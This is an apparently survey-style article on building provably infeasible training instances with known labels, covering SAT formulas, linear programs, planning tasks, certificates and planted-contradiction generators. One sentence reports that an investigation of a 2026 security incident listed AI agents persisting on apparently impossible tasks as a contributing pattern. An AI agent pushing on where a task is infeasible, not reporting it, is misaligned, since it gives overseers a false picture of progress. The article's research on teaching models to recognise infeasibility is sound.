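# Generating provably infeasible training instances with known labels

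## What makes an instance infeasible, and how its label can be known

A provably infeasible training instance is a problem with provably no solution that is used to train a machine-learning model. Researchers mix such instances with solvable ones to teach language models, and agents built on them, to recognise and report impossible tasks. Most of the instances come from fields where a program can check the answers: logical formulas, linear inequalities, formal theorems, planning tasks and puzzles. Labelling them is difficult because a program can check a proposed solution by trying it, but can't check a claim that no solution exists in the same way. Whoever trains the model therefore has to know the right answer beforehand.

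### Why reporting "no solution exists" never pays on solvable tasks

Reinforcement learning makes rewarded behaviour more likely. Suppose an agent is trained this way on tasks that all have solutions, earning 1 for a correct solution and 0 for anything else. On a hard task, it can attempt a solution, which works with probability *p*, or report that none exists. The attempt earns *p* on average, while the report earns 0 because it is always wrong. Even a wild guess with a one in a thousand chance of success is therefore better than reporting that no solution exists.

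*Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (Arora, Liu and colleagues, 2026) starts from the same observation and gives the agent a smaller reward for a safe fallback, such as abstaining. This helps with a different problem, because the goal in its maze experiment is always reachable. An agent that turns back to the safe square can have learned that it will probably fail, but not that the maze has no path to the goal.

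Measurements mostly fit the argument. In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) trained four open models on answerable competition mathematics, then gave them problems made unanswerable, for instance by deleting a condition. The models refused at most 2% of them. In *Learning the Boundary of Solvability*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Llama3-8B on solvable puzzles and mathematics only. Its accuracy on solvable problems rose from 15.9% to 39.6%, while its detection of unsolvable ones fell from 34.6% to 4.1%. But their Qwen3-4B's detection rate rose from 38.8% to 62.6% after solvable-only training. The reward therefore gives a model no reason to learn to report that a problem is unsolvable, but whether training weakens an existing tendency to do so seems to depend on the model.

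Agents can miss most infeasible instances while almost never making a false infeasibility report, meaning a claim that a feasible instance has no solution. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues, 2026) gave planning tasks to four models from the GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 families. The models recognised an unsolvable task in 32 of 360 attempts and made a false infeasibility report once in 1,440. These are old models without training for long reasoning, and newer ones can do far better. Gemini 3 detected 84.1% of the unsolvable problems in Peng and colleagues' collection. Failing to recognise infeasibility still has practical consequences. *Agentic Self-Awareness* (Chen, Hayashi and colleagues, 2026) notes that OpenAI's investigation of a 2026 security incident at Hugging Face listed persistence on apparently impossible tasks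 among the contributing patterns.

### Instances, solutions and certificates

An instance is one concrete problem. It is feasible if it has at least one solution and infeasible if it has none, regardless of who searches or for how long. A certificate is evidence that a program can check to confirm either label.

In logic the instances are formulas. A formula is a set of clauses that must all hold, and a clause is a list of variables or negated variables with "or" between them. Gal, Ascher and Haber (2026), in *Target-Aware Data Augmentation for SAT Prediction*, give a small feasible example, (x₁ or not x₂) and (x₂ or x₃). Setting x₁ and x₂ to true satisfies both clauses, and this assignment is the certificate. Such a formula has the label SAT, for satisfiable. A formula that no assignment satisfies has the label UNSAT, and the plainest case is (x₁) and (not x₁). *Evaluating Robustness of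 Reasoning Models on Parameterized Logical Problems* (2026) contains a less obvious one, with six clauses over five variables:

(not v₁ or not v₂), (v₂ or v₃), (not v₃ or not v₁), (v₁ or v₄), (not v₄ or not v₅), (v₅ or v₁)

If v₁ is true, then v₂ must be false, so v₃ must be true, so v₁ must be false. If v₁ is false, then v₄ must be true, so v₅ must be false, so v₁ must be true. These two chains are a certificate, and checking them is much quicker than trying all 32 assignments. Any longer formula that contains the six clauses is also UNSAT, because extra clauses can only rule assignments out. A subset of clauses that has no solution is called an unsatisfiable core.

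Solving a linear program means finding numbers that satisfy a list of linear inequalities, usually the best such numbers by some measure. The system x + y ≥ 3, x ≤ 2, y ≤ 2 is feasible, since x = y = 2 works. If both limits are lowered to 1, the system becomes infeasible. The certificate is the addition of x ≤ 1 and y ≤ 1, which gives x + y ≤ 2 and contradicts x + y ≥ 3. Feasibility also depends on which numbers the instance permits. Gal and colleagues translate clauses into inequalities over 0 and 1, so that (x₁ or not x₂ or x₃) becomes x₁ + (1 − x₂) + x₃ ≥ 1. Translating (a or b), (a or not b), (not a or b) and (not a or not b) this way gives four inequalities that no choice of 0 and 1 satisfies, although a = b = ½ satisfies them all.

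For theorems, an instance is a statement together with axioms and rules of inference, and a solution is a proof of the statement. "The sum of two even numbers is even" is feasible because 2a + 2b = 2(a + b). "The sum of two odd numbers is odd" is infeasible, provided the rules of arithmetic prove nothing false, and its certificate is the counterexample 1 + 1 = 2.

A planning task consists of possible states, actions that lead from one state to another, a starting state and a goal. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues define a plan as valid if each action is applicable in the state where it is taken and the last state satisfies the goal. Putting block A on block B is feasible when both are clear, and the plan "pick up A, stack it on B" is the certificate. One of their infeasible tasks requires a cyclic tower, in which every block rests on another block of the same tower. In another, they removed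 the only truck from the city where a delivery has to end. The certificate for this task can be a property that no action changes, namely that the city has no truck. Trucks stay in their own city and no action creates one, so nothing can carry the parcel on from the airport.

### Infeasible, unsolved, false, or merely unprovable

Saying that an instance has no solution is a stronger claim than saying that a search found none. Chen and colleagues treat feasibility as fixed by the task, and success as dependent on the agent as well. In their example, an agent is told to recover eleven records when only five ever existed. This task is infeasible because no amount of skill can recover the other six. An agent that fails to recover five existing records has failed at a feasible task.

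*Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?* describes a 2026 method for making agent tasks infeasible. The method runs several agents on a task, then removes the tools that every successful run used. The resulting task is probably infeasible in most cases, but this is weaker than a proof because the label depends on the observed runs. If the task can be completed without the removed tools in a way that no run tried, the label is wrong.

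For theorems, a false statement also differs from one that merely does not follow from the given rules. Suppose the only rules are that Ann is taller than Bo and that Ann is taller than Cy. "Bo is taller than Ann" is false because the rules refute it. "Bo is taller than Cy" does not follow, and neither does its opposite. Two drawings that fit the rules show this, one with Bo taller than Cy and one with Bo shorter. Neither statement has a proof, so both proof tasks are infeasible, but a model that calls the second statement false is wrong.

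Questions with missing information need similar care. In an example from Shi and colleagues, someone writes consecutive positive integers on a blackboard and erases one, leaving numbers that average 35 7/17. In the original problem the first integer is 1, so the list must be 1 to 69 and the erased number 7. Without that condition, the list 27 to 44 with 37 erased also fits. Because the question now has more than one possible answer, the correct reply is "I don't know", which Shi and colleagues reward, rather than "no solution exists".

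### A solution is short to check, a proof of absence may not be

*Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets too dangerous* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) uses Sudoku to explain why some problems are hard: finding the solution can be painstaking, while checking a completed grid takes seconds. Complexity theory, which studies how the resources needed to solve a problem grow with its size, groups questions of this type into the class NP. These are the yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has a short certificate that a program can check quickly. "Does this formula have a satisfying assignment?" is in NP because the assignment is the certificate. coNP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which every "no" has such a certificate. "Is this formula unsatisfiable?" is in coNP because a satisfying assignment proves that the answer is no. No known type of certificate is always short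 when the answer is yes.

Every unsatisfiable formula has a certificate proving that no assignment satisfies it. Serrano, Gallagher and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Satisfied*, describe one standard form, the resolution proof, which uses a single rule: from (A or x) and (B or not x), infer (A or B). For example, the rule derives "a" from (a or b) and (a or not b), and "not a" from (not a or b) and (not a or not b). Applied to "a" and "not a", it derives the empty clause, which no assignment satisfies. Every unsatisfiable formula has a resolution proof, but on some families of formulas the proof's length grows exponentially. The number of assignments to check also grows exponentially, reaching 1,048,576 at 20 variables.

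The usual conjecture, NP ≠ coNP, is that no form of proof stays short for every infeasible formula. Proving it would also prove that P ≠ NP, meaning that some solutions are harder to find than to check. Basu and Sabin report that whether P ≠ NP was publicly open on 28 November 2026, so NP ≠ coNP is also unproved.

The limits changed in October 2026, when Anthropic (2026) proved in *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* that formulas with three entries per clause can be decided in subexponential time, which refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The record of such a run is a certificate, so proofs that no solution exists can also be subexponential in length, though they may still be far too long to write down. Little changes in practice for anyone who labels training data. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that OpenAI's parallel algorithm is still an exhaustive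 search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, which covers anything a computer can store.

This asymmetry does not apply to linear inequalities over the real numbers. An infeasible system always has a short certificate, which is a list of weights that makes the weighted sum of the inequalities a contradiction such as 0 ≥ 1.

### Where a trustworthy label comes from

The way an instance is constructed can establish its label. Gal and colleagues build an unsatisfiable formula by adding clauses to a small contradiction, so nobody has to solve the formula to know its label. Serrano and colleagues prove that their generator of labeled instances returns only unsatisfiable formulas when set to produce them. Trusting these labels means trusting a short argument and the code that implements it.

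The label can also come from an exact solver, a program that, given enough time, either finds a solution or proves that none exists. If the solver stops before doing either, it produces no label. For the game of 24, where the player combines given numbers by arithmetic to reach 24, Peng and colleagues use a program that tries every possible expression with exact fractions. For mazes, they use a search that visits every reachable square. Gal and colleagues timed the production of one SAT and one UNSAT formula in the range where random formulas turn from mostly satisfiable to mostly unsatisfiable. Generating formulas and testing them with the solver CaDiCaL took about 9 milliseconds at 100 variables, 525 at 200 and 4,080 at 250. Their own construction took about 9 milliseconds at 250 variables.

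The last source is a checked proof, such as a resolution derivation, a list of weights or a counterexample. A small independent program checks each step, so it does not matter whether the proof came from a person, a language model or a solver with bugs. The drawback is the length of the proof. These sources combine well because many solvers can write out a proof as they work, and a contradiction that a generator deliberately inserts can also serve as the certificate.

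A language model's judgment is a much weaker basis for a label. Shi and colleagues had o3-mini rewrite answerable problems into unanswerable ones, and two of the authors reviewed 300 of the results by hand. The rewriting was correct in 86.93% of cases, compared with 66.78% for GPT-4o. Even at the better rate, about one in eight of these training problems has a label that may reward the wrong reply. The reviewers agreed only moderately with each other (a kappa of 0.519, where 1 is perfect), which suggests that such labels are hard to verify after the fact. In Peng and colleagues' dataset, search or a solver determines the labels of the puzzles, but the labels of the mathematics training problems depend largely on the verdict of a DeepSeek model, which is shown the intended contradiction if it misses it unaided.

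### Four views on producing the instances

Gal and colleagues, like Serrano and colleagues, favour planting a contradiction, which means choosing the source of infeasibility first and then building the instance around it. This is fast at any size.

Others edit a solvable instance. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues made their unsolvable tasks by slightly modifying solvable ones. The simplest version of this is the one-edit pair, a feasible and an infeasible instance that differ in a single small detail. Gal and colleagues warn that changing one connection in a formula can flip its label unnoticed, so an edited instance needs its own proof. Peng and colleagues block a maze at a junction that all its valid paths share, then search the maze again to confirm that no valid path remains.

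A third approach is to sample instances freely and label them with an exact solver, as Peng and colleagues do for the game of 24. *Unsat Core Prediction through Polarity-Aware Representation Learning over Clause-Literal Hypergraphs* (2026) mixes approaches, using random generators from two earlier projects, NeuroSAT and G4SATBench, to produce 80,000 training pairs of satisfiable and unsatisfiable formulas at each difficulty level.

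Sceptics doubt that any fast generator can produce the instances that matter. Serrano and colleagues cite a theorem that a fast generator of guaranteed-hard instances would settle P versus NP.

All of these methods can leave artifacts, which are features that correlate with the label but don't make an instance feasible or infeasible. The simplest example is length. *The Geometry of Logic* (2026) uses 2,000 formulas over 20 variables from SATLIB, a public collection. The 1,000 satisfiable formulas have 91 clauses each, and the 1,000 unsatisfiable ones have 110. The paper uses them for a different task, checking given assignments, but a model trained to predict their labels could get every one right by counting clauses. Such a rule is a shortcut, meaning that it predicts the label from surface statistics without solving anything. Duplicating 19 clauses in one of the satisfiable formulas would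 bring it to 110 clauses without changing its solutions, and the counting rule would wrongly label it infeasible.

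## Building formulas around a contradiction

Extra clauses can't undo a contradiction, so planting one makes the label certain even for formulas that are too large or too hard for any solver. The computation needed grows only with the length of the formula. The contradiction may still be easy to find, and the generators differ mainly in how they try to make it harder to find.

### Every sign pattern over a few variables

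The core that Gal and colleagues use is about the simplest possible. Their generator picks *w* variables and writes down every clause that contains all of them, one for each combination of negated and unnegated variables. There are 2^*w* such clauses. Any assignment makes exactly one of them false, namely the clause in which every sign is the opposite of the variable's value, so no assignment satisfies them all. Their worked example has *w* = 2 and therefore four clauses:

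(x₁ or x₂), (x₁ or not x₂), (not x₁ or x₂), (not x₁ or not x₂)

If x₁ is true and x₂ is false, the third clause fails. Changing x₂ to true satisfies the third clause but makes the fourth fail. The generator sets *w* to the most common clause length in the benchmark it imitates. In 3-SAT, every clause has three literals (a literal is a variable or a negated variable), so the core has eight clauses.

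The rest of the formula is filler. At the start, the generator draws a random reference assignment. For each filler clause, it then draws a length, a set of variables and a slack, which is the number of literals the reference assignment makes true, minus one. A three-literal clause with only true literals, for example, has slack 2. The generator chooses the signs of the literals to produce that slack. In the example formula, the reference assignment makes x₃ true and x₄ false. A two-literal clause with slack 0 needs one true and one false literal, so the generator writes (x₃ or x₄). The four core clauses and this one make up the finished UNSAT formula.

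The same procedure without the core produces satisfiable formulas. The reference assignment makes at least one literal true in each of their clauses, so it is the certificate of satisfiability. An UNSAT formula from this generator is therefore a satisfiable formula with a core added, and the reference assignment violates exactly one of its clauses.

The slack matters because planting an assignment can bias the signs of the formula's literals. An assignment satisfies seven of the eight sign patterns for a three-literal clause. If a generator picks among those seven at random, an average of 12 in every 21 literals agree with the planted assignment, compared with half for an arbitrary one. Each variable therefore tends to appear more often with the sign that matches its planted value. Gal and colleagues instead draw the slack from the distribution they measured in the benchmark, separately for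 SAT and UNSAT formulas, so that this bias is about as strong in the generated formulas as in the benchmark.

The speed advantage over solving grows quickly with size, as the median times for producing one SAT and one UNSAT formula show.

| Variables | Clauses | Sampling and solving with CaDiCaL | Construction by Gal and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 213 | 2.26 ms | 1.81 ms |
| 100 | 426 | 8.98 ms | 3.64 ms |
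| 250 | 1,064 | 4,080 ms | 9.32 ms |
| 500 | 2,129 | about 10⁸ ms (extrapolated) | 19.3 ms |
| 1,000 | 4,258 | about 10¹⁶ ms (extrapolated) | 39.0 ms |

The extrapolated times are a little over a day and roughly 300,000 years. They come from a fit to measured times, which stop at 250 variables, so Gal and colleagues' 10¹⁴ speedup for 1,000 variables is a projection. The solver times also exclude the time needed to write and check a proof for each UNSAT formula, which would widen the gap.

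Speed is a much weaker reason to use the construction when formulas are small. At 50 variables it saves less than half a millisecond, and a formula of that size, with 213 clauses, is already a long text for a language model to read. The two columns also cover different kinds of formulas. The solver labels random formulas whose smallest contradiction may involve a large share of the clauses, whereas anyone who looks at the right eight clauses of a constructed 3-SAT formula can refute it immediately.

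### What networks learned from planted formulas

Gal and colleagues trained a graph neural network on up to 10,000 generated formulas. This kind of network treats a formula as a set of connected nodes and passes messages between them. The researchers tested it on the easy 3-SAT formulas in G4SATBench, a public benchmark. The test set has 200 formulas with 10 to 40 variables, and half are satisfiable, so guessing gives 50% accuracy.

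When the network was trained on generic planted data, its accuracy stayed just above chance no matter how many formulas it was given. In this data, the SAT formulas had a planted assignment and uniformly sampled clauses, and the UNSAT formulas had a planted contradiction and random filler. With slack-matched data, accuracy started near chance and climbed to 64.0%, while a version of the network without the extra signal about violated constraints reached 60.5%. With only 200 test formulas, the margin of error is about seven points either way, so 64% is clearly better than guessing, but the difference between the two networks could be luck.

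The score is still low for formulas that a solver can decide in a couple of milliseconds. The failure of the generic data is probably the more useful result. The network likely fitted regularities of the generator, such as the lean towards planted values, that didn't help on the benchmark. Matching the slack removes one such regularity but leaves the core, which is eight clauses with every sign pattern over the same three variables. Such a block almost never occurs by chance, so a network could learn to spot it, and an earlier network called NeuroUNSAT did learn to detect the contradictions planted in its training formulas. Gal and colleagues acknowledge that models may overfit to artifacts of their generator. But the benchmark's random formulas should contain hardly any of these blocks, so a network that had learned only to spot them would have scored about 50%.

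The same data helped more with a related task, proposing an assignment that violates as few clauses as possible. On satisfiable formulas with 40 to 200 variables, assignments from the NLocalSAT network satisfied 94.4% of the clauses after training on 250 generated formulas and 99.0% after training on 10,000. Random assignments satisfy 87.5% of three-literal clauses. Adding 40,000 generated formulas to the benchmark's own 1,600 raised the share of clauses satisfied by Gal and colleagues' network from 94.2% to 95.1%. However, an assignment that satisfies 99% of the clauses doesn't establish whether the formula has a solution, so it can't be used to label the formula.

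### Growing a contradiction backwards

Serrano and colleagues produce more varied cores by running a resolution proof in reverse. They start from the empty clause and repeatedly replace some clause C by two clauses, (C or x) and (C or not x), where x is a variable that C does not contain. Since x is either true or false, any assignment that satisfies both new clauses also satisfies C. The new formula therefore can't have a solution unless the old one had, and the first formula had none. Two rounds might look like this:

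1. the empty clause
2. (x₁), (not x₁)
3. (x₁ or x₂), (x₁ or not x₂), (not x₁ or x₃), (not x₁ or not x₃)

The steps form a resolution proof when read from the last line to the first, so the certificate grows along with the formula. If each round splits every clause on the same variable, *w* rounds give exactly the 2^*w* core of Gal and colleagues. Splitting on different variables in different branches, as in the third line, gives contradictions with less obvious patterns.

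In this simple form, each split makes the clauses one literal longer. Serrano and colleagues avoid this by usually putting each old literal in only one of the two new clauses. For example, (a or b) can become (a or c) and (b or not c). Resolving these two on c gives back (a or b), so the argument still holds. Once the core has reached a chosen depth, the generator fills the formula with random clauses. Serrano and colleagues defend the general design by pointing out that real-world problems often contain a small core among many clauses. About 84% of the unsatisfiable formulas in their training mixture had a shallow core. For about 11% of the unsatisfiable formulas, they planted the core in a formula from their satisfiable generator so that the statistics of the two classes would match.

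The generator runs on a graphics processor and produced 530 formulas a second at 15 variables and 128 a second at 1,500. The NeuroSAT generator, which calls a solver on an ordinary processor, produced fewer than 0.7 a second at 15 variables. Serrano and colleagues needed the speed because their training used billions of formulas. With a NeuroSAT-like generator, producing the data took longer than training once formulas had around 150 variables.

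They then trained a transformer, the type of network behind language models, to predict labels, and tested it on problems from the 2022 SAT Competition. It was right on 75% of problems with up to 150 variables and on 60.38% of those with up to 1,500. How far this is above guessing depends on the share of satisfiable problems in the test set. Testing on problems from other sources is still a strength, because artifacts of the training generator are less likely to help the model there.

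More worryingly, Serrano and colleagues found that accuracy on formulas with up to 41 variables from the NeuroSAT generator was either 99% or 75%, depending on one setting of the generator for *satisfiable* formulas. They describe the effect as surprising and don't explain it. The setting controls slack, Gal and colleagues' term for the number of literals in each clause that agree with the planted assignment. Since the setting doesn't affect the planted contradictions, the 24-point difference suggests that the network relied heavily on the statistics of the satisfiable formulas.

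Growing formulas backwards also limits which formulas can be generated, because each split adds one step to the proof. A contradiction whose shortest resolution proof has a billion steps would take about a billion splits. Serrano and colleagues prove that a restricted version of their generator eventually produces every unsatisfiable formula with a core whose proof is at most proportional in length to the formula. It cannot produce formulas that only have much longer proofs, and they see little point in extending it to do so, because it would become far too slow.

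### Contradictions that follow from counting

Some formulas that this method can't generate are still easy to write down and label with certainty, because a short argument proves them infeasible. Resolution cannot express that argument efficiently.

The best-known family encodes the impossible task of putting *n* + 1 pigeons into *n* holes without sharing. The variable p(i, j) is true if pigeon i goes into hole j. Each pigeon has a clause (p(i, 1) or p(i, 2) or … or p(i, n)) that requires it to have a hole. Each hole has a clause (not p(i, j) or not p(k, j)) for every pair of pigeons, which keeps the two from sharing it. Three pigeons and two holes give nine clauses over six variables. Every formula in the family can be labeled unsatisfiable because there are more pigeons than holes. But Haken (1985), in *The intractability of resolution*, proved that no polynomial bounds the length of the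 family's shortest resolution proofs. The survey *Proof Complexity and SAT Solving* (2019) gives a lower bound that is exponential in *n*.

Tseitin formulas, named after the logician Grigori Tseitin, use parity instead. They start from a graph, a set of points with edges between some of them. Each edge is a variable and each point has a label, 0 or 1. The clauses for a point require the number of true edges at that point to be odd if its label is 1 and even if its label is 0. The generator chooses the labels so that their sum is odd. Adding up the true edges over all points should then give an odd number, but this sum counts every edge twice, once at each end, so it is even. A triangle with edges a, b and c and the label 1 at every corner is a small case:

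(a or b), (not a or not b), (b or c), (not b or not c), (c or a), (not c or not a)

Each corner requires its two edges to differ, and three values can't all differ from one another when only true and false are available.

The triangle is easy to refute by hand. For resolution to fail, the graph has to be an expander, which roughly means that every group of points up to a certain size has many edges leading out of it. Alasdair Urquhart proved in 1987 that Tseitin formulas on expanders need resolution proofs exponential in the size of the formula. This bound is stronger than Haken's, because a pigeonhole formula grows with the cube of *n* and its proofs are exponential only in *n*. Expanders are easy to generate. *Proof Complexity and SAT Solving* notes that a random graph in which every point has the same number of edges is an excellent expander with overwhelming probability.

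The argument for construction is strongest for these families. Most modern solvers use a method called conflict-driven clause learning, and a run of such a solver on an unsatisfiable formula contains a resolution proof. A solver limited to this method therefore cannot finish faster than the shortest resolution proof allows, but writing the formula down takes almost no time. The pigeonhole formula with ten holes has 110 variables and 561 clauses. The shortest proof grows exponentially with the number of holes, while the label remains just as certain.

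In *Long Proofs of (Seemingly) Simple Formulas*, Mikša and Nordström studied an even more compact family. Each formula has 4*n* + 1 variables, which the generator divides at random into groups of four and one group of five. At least two variables in each group of four must be true, and at least three in the group of five. The generator then divides the same variables into groups a second time and imposes the same minimums on the number of false ones. The first division requires at least 2*n* + 1 true variables and the second at least 2*n* + 1 false ones, for a total of 4*n* + 2, one more than the formula has. Mikša and Nordström proved that these random formulas almost always need exponentially long resolution proofs. In their experiments, the formulas became too hard for the leading solvers at slightly above 100 variables. A formula with 105 variables has only 220 clauses of three literals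 each.

Yet one solver, Sat4j, took less than a second to solve a 105-variable formula whose inventors had published it as a challenge. Sat4j can recognise groups of clauses that encode "at least two of these four" and reason about the numbers directly. Haken's paper has a similar qualification. The pigeonhole formulas have proofs of polynomial length in extended resolution, which may introduce new variables as abbreviations. "Hard" in these theorems therefore means hard for one method of proof. Conversely, a more regular version of Mikša and Nordström's formulas has short resolution proofs, but in practice it was the hardest of all for the solvers until the experimenters specified the order in which to try the variables.

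A model that had learned to count could refute these formulas in a few lines for the right reason, but a model could also just learn that formulas about pigeons and holes are always UNSAT. To prevent this, the training data would also need formulas with as many holes as pigeons, which look much the same but have solutions.

### Why added clauses make a formula easy

Contradictions from industry tend to be less tidy than these. When engineers optimise a circuit, they check that it still computes the same function by building a formula that is unsatisfiable if it does. More than 99% of these formulas are unsatisfiable. In *HardCore Generation* (NeurIPS 2024), Cotnareanu, Zhang and colleagues set out to generate more formulas of this type to train models that predict how long a solver will take. The formulas in their collection have 1,328 variables and 5,167 clauses on average, and the solver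 Kissat takes about six and a half minutes on a typical one.

Earlier neural generators produced formulas that structurally resembled industrial ones but took solvers almost no time, a failure that Cotnareanu and colleagues call hardness collapse. It happens because a solver has to refute only one core, so a formula is about as hard as its easiest core, and adding random filler always risks creating an easy one. Suppose a formula with a large, difficult contradiction also contains (A or B), (not A or B) and (A or not B). Setting A and B to true satisfies these three clauses. If the generator then adds (not A or not B), the four clauses form a core, and a solver can ignore the difficult contradiction.

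HardCore repairs the damage in four steps:

1. It extracts the core of a real unsatisfiable formula and keeps those clauses unchanged.
2. It adds random clauses around them.
3. It looks for the core of the resulting formula and adds a new literal to one of the clauses in it. In the example, (A or B) becomes (A or B or C), and setting A and B to false and C to true now satisfies all four clauses.
4. It repeats the third step as many times as there are added clauses.

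Each round removes one easy core, and after enough rounds the original contradiction should be the easiest one left. The label remains certain because the original core is still in the formula. Cotnareanu (2024) states in *Generating Hard and Realistic Boolean (Un)Satisfiability Problems*, a thesis on the same method, that this guarantee depends on never modifying the original core clauses.

Finding a core normally requires solving the formula first, and HardCore has to find a core hundreds of times for each formula it generates. An older generator, HardSATGEN, runs a solver each time and takes 6,441 seconds per formula. Cotnareanu and colleagues instead use a graph neural network to predict which clauses belong to the core. They trained it on 15,000 examples derived from only 15 formulas, and it finds 96% of the core clauses. A mistake by the network can leave an easy core in place or lengthen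 a harmless clause, but it can't make the label wrong, because the method never changes the original core. A solver still has to refute each original formula once.

HardCore takes 4.3 seconds per formula, so generating 1,000 formulas takes 72 minutes, compared with 75 days for HardSATGEN. The solving time of its formulas averaged 176% of the originals' time, against a target of 100%. HardSATGEN's averaged 267%, and W2SAT and G2MILP, two fast generators without any protection against easy cores, were at about 0%. Cotnareanu also found that the refinement made some collapsed formulas more than 200 times harder, while formulas that were already hard stayed hard, some becoming harder and others easier.

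The generated formulas also improved the prediction of solving times. Adding them to the training data cut the average error by roughly 20 to 50% on circuit formulas and random ones. On Tseitin formulas from the SAT Competition, the error fell by only about 4 to 7%, and it rose when the training set had just ten original formulas. These experiments provide little evidence about whether a model would learn to recognise infeasibility, because every formula in them is unsatisfiable. A mixed training set would need satisfiable formulas from another source, and a model could use any systematic difference between the two sources to predict the label. Cotnareanu and colleagues suggest that a similar method for satisfiable formulas could preserve the backbone, meaning the variables that have the same value in every solution.

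### Fusing two contradictions

People who test solvers also need formulas whose labels are certain, and they can't get those labels from the solver under test. Winterer, Zhang and Su (2020), in *Validating SMT Solvers via Semantic Fusion*, build such formulas from ones whose labels they already know. They test SMT solvers, which handle numbers and text as well as true/false values.

To fuse two unsatisfiable formulas, the method picks a variable x from the first and y from the second, and introduces a new variable z with the condition z = x + y. Under this condition z − y is another way of writing x, and z − x another way of writing y. The method replaces some occurrences of x and y accordingly and joins the two formulas with "or". Take "x > 0 and x < 0" as the first formula and "y > 5 and y < 3" as the second. One possible result is:

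z = x + y, and ((x > 0 and z − y < 0) or (z − x > 5 and y < 3))

Neither half looks contradictory until the solver uses the equation for z. The solver also has to refute both halves because they are joined with "or", whereas refuting one would be enough if they were joined with "and". Two satisfiable formulas can be fused in a similar way, using "and" instead of "or", so the same kind of rewriting can produce instances with either label.

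A fused formula's contradictions are no deeper than those in the original formulas, and the extra variable shows that fusion was used. Fusion still hid the contradictions well enough to expose dozens of bugs in Z3 and CVC4, two leading solvers, many of which caused a solver to give the wrong label.

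## Building infeasible linear programs, graphs, puzzles and planning tasks

Planting also works outside logic, wherever a short argument proves that one part of an instance has no solution and the rest of the instance cannot make it solvable. How easy the planted part is to spot depends on the type of problem. A contradiction between linear inequalities needs to be disguised, while an unsolvable sliding-tile puzzle looks just like a solvable one.

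### Farkas' lemma as a generator

Farkas' lemma guarantees that every system of linear inequalities with no solution has a certificate of infeasibility. The system can be written as Ax ≤ b, where x is the list of unknowns, each row of A holds the coefficients of one inequality, and b holds the right-hand sides. It has no solution exactly when there are weights y ≥ 0, one per inequality, with yA = 0 and y·b < 0. These weights are the certificate, because adding up the weighted inequalities cancels the unknowns and leaves 0 ≤ y·b, which is false.

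A generator can therefore choose the weights first:

1. Choose all rows but one at random, with their right-hand sides.
2. Choose a positive weight for each of these rows, and give the missing row the weight 1.
3. Set the coefficients of the missing row to minus the weighted sum of the others.
4. Set its right-hand side to minus the weighted sum of the other right-hand sides, and subtract a positive margin.
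5. Add any further inequalities as filler, with weight 0.

Suppose the chosen rows are x₁ + 2x₂ ≤ 4 and x₁ − x₂ ≤ 1, both with weight 1. Adding them gives 2x₁ + x₂ ≤ 5. With a margin of 1, the last row is −2x₁ − x₂ ≤ −6, or 2x₁ + x₂ ≥ 6, which contradicts the sum. Replacing the 6 with a 4 gives a feasible twin, with x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 1 as a solution. With more rows or filler, a smaller number in the last row may not be enough to make the system feasible. In that case, the generator should choose a solution in advance and set the right-hand sides so that the solution satisfies every row.

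There is less reason to use planting here than for formulas, because solvers decide linear programs quickly and can usually return the weights themselves. But planting lets the generator choose the number of rows with positive weight, which determines how many inequalities a model may have to combine, and the margin, which determines how narrowly the system fails. The labels are also exact, whereas most solvers work with rounded numbers and tolerate tiny violations. *The Laplacian $S_{n,n}$ conjecture is true* (2026) contains a proof that uses a version of the lemma for equations with nonnegative unknowns. Its certificates consist of integers, so checking them takes only addition and multiplication.

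### Disguising the computed row

The computed row tends to have more nonzero coefficients than the other rows. If ten rows over 50 variables each have three nonzero coefficients in random places, their weighted sum has about 23 nonzero coefficients. The computed row's coefficients also tend to be larger, since the generator multiplies each row by its weight before adding. A feasible twin with the same left-hand sides stops these features from predicting the label, although a model could still learn to look only at the longest row.

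Rescaling hides the size of the coefficients. The inequality x₁ − x₂ ≤ 1 has the same solutions as 3x₁ − 3x₂ ≤ 3, and only its weight changes, from 1 to ⅓. Mixing rows hides the density, but it can make the system feasible. Adding half of x₁ + 2x₂ ≤ 4 to x₁ − x₂ ≤ 1 gives 1.5x₁ ≤ 3, or x₁ ≤ 2. If this replaces x₁ − x₂ ≤ 1, the system is still infeasible. But adding *twice* x₁ + 2x₂ ≤ 4 gives x₁ + x₂ ≤ 3, and this replacement discards information that the contradiction needed, so x₁ = 3, x₂ = 0 satisfies everything, including 2x₁ + x₂ ≥ 6. To keep the label, the generator must add a multiple no larger than the weight of the added row divided by the weight of the row it changes.

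Equations avoid this problem because subtracting an equation undoes adding it. The inequality x₁ + 2x₂ ≤ 4 becomes x₁ + 2x₂ + s = 4 with a new unknown s ≥ 0. A generator can then combine the equations in any reversible way without changing the label.

In *Exact duals and short certificates of infeasibility and weak infeasibility*, Liu and Pataki (2015) tested this kind of disguise on semidefinite programs, where the unknown is a symmetric matrix that must have no negative eigenvalues. This generalises the requirement that numbers be nonnegative. Their generator writes a few equations that plainly contradict the eigenvalue requirement and adds arbitrary ones. An optional "messing step" then uses random invertible integer matrices to mix the equations and change the coordinates. The table shows how many of 100 infeasible instances each solver recognised when the unknown matrix had ten rows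 and columns.

| Solver | 10 equations, clean | 10 equations, messy | 20 equations, clean | 20 equations, messy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeDuMi | 87 | 27 | 100 | 100 |
| SDPT3 | 10 | 5 | 100 | 96 |
| MOSEK | 63 | 17 | 100 | 100 |
| SeDuMi with preprocessing | 100 | 27 | 100 | 100 |

The preprocessing looks for structure that reveals the contradiction, so it is the closest thing in this experiment to a model that recognises the generator. With 10 equations, it helped a great deal on clean instances but not at all on messy ones. With 20 equations, it hardly mattered whether an instance was clean or messy, probably because more of those instances have an ordinary Farkas certificate, which the solvers can find without preprocessing.

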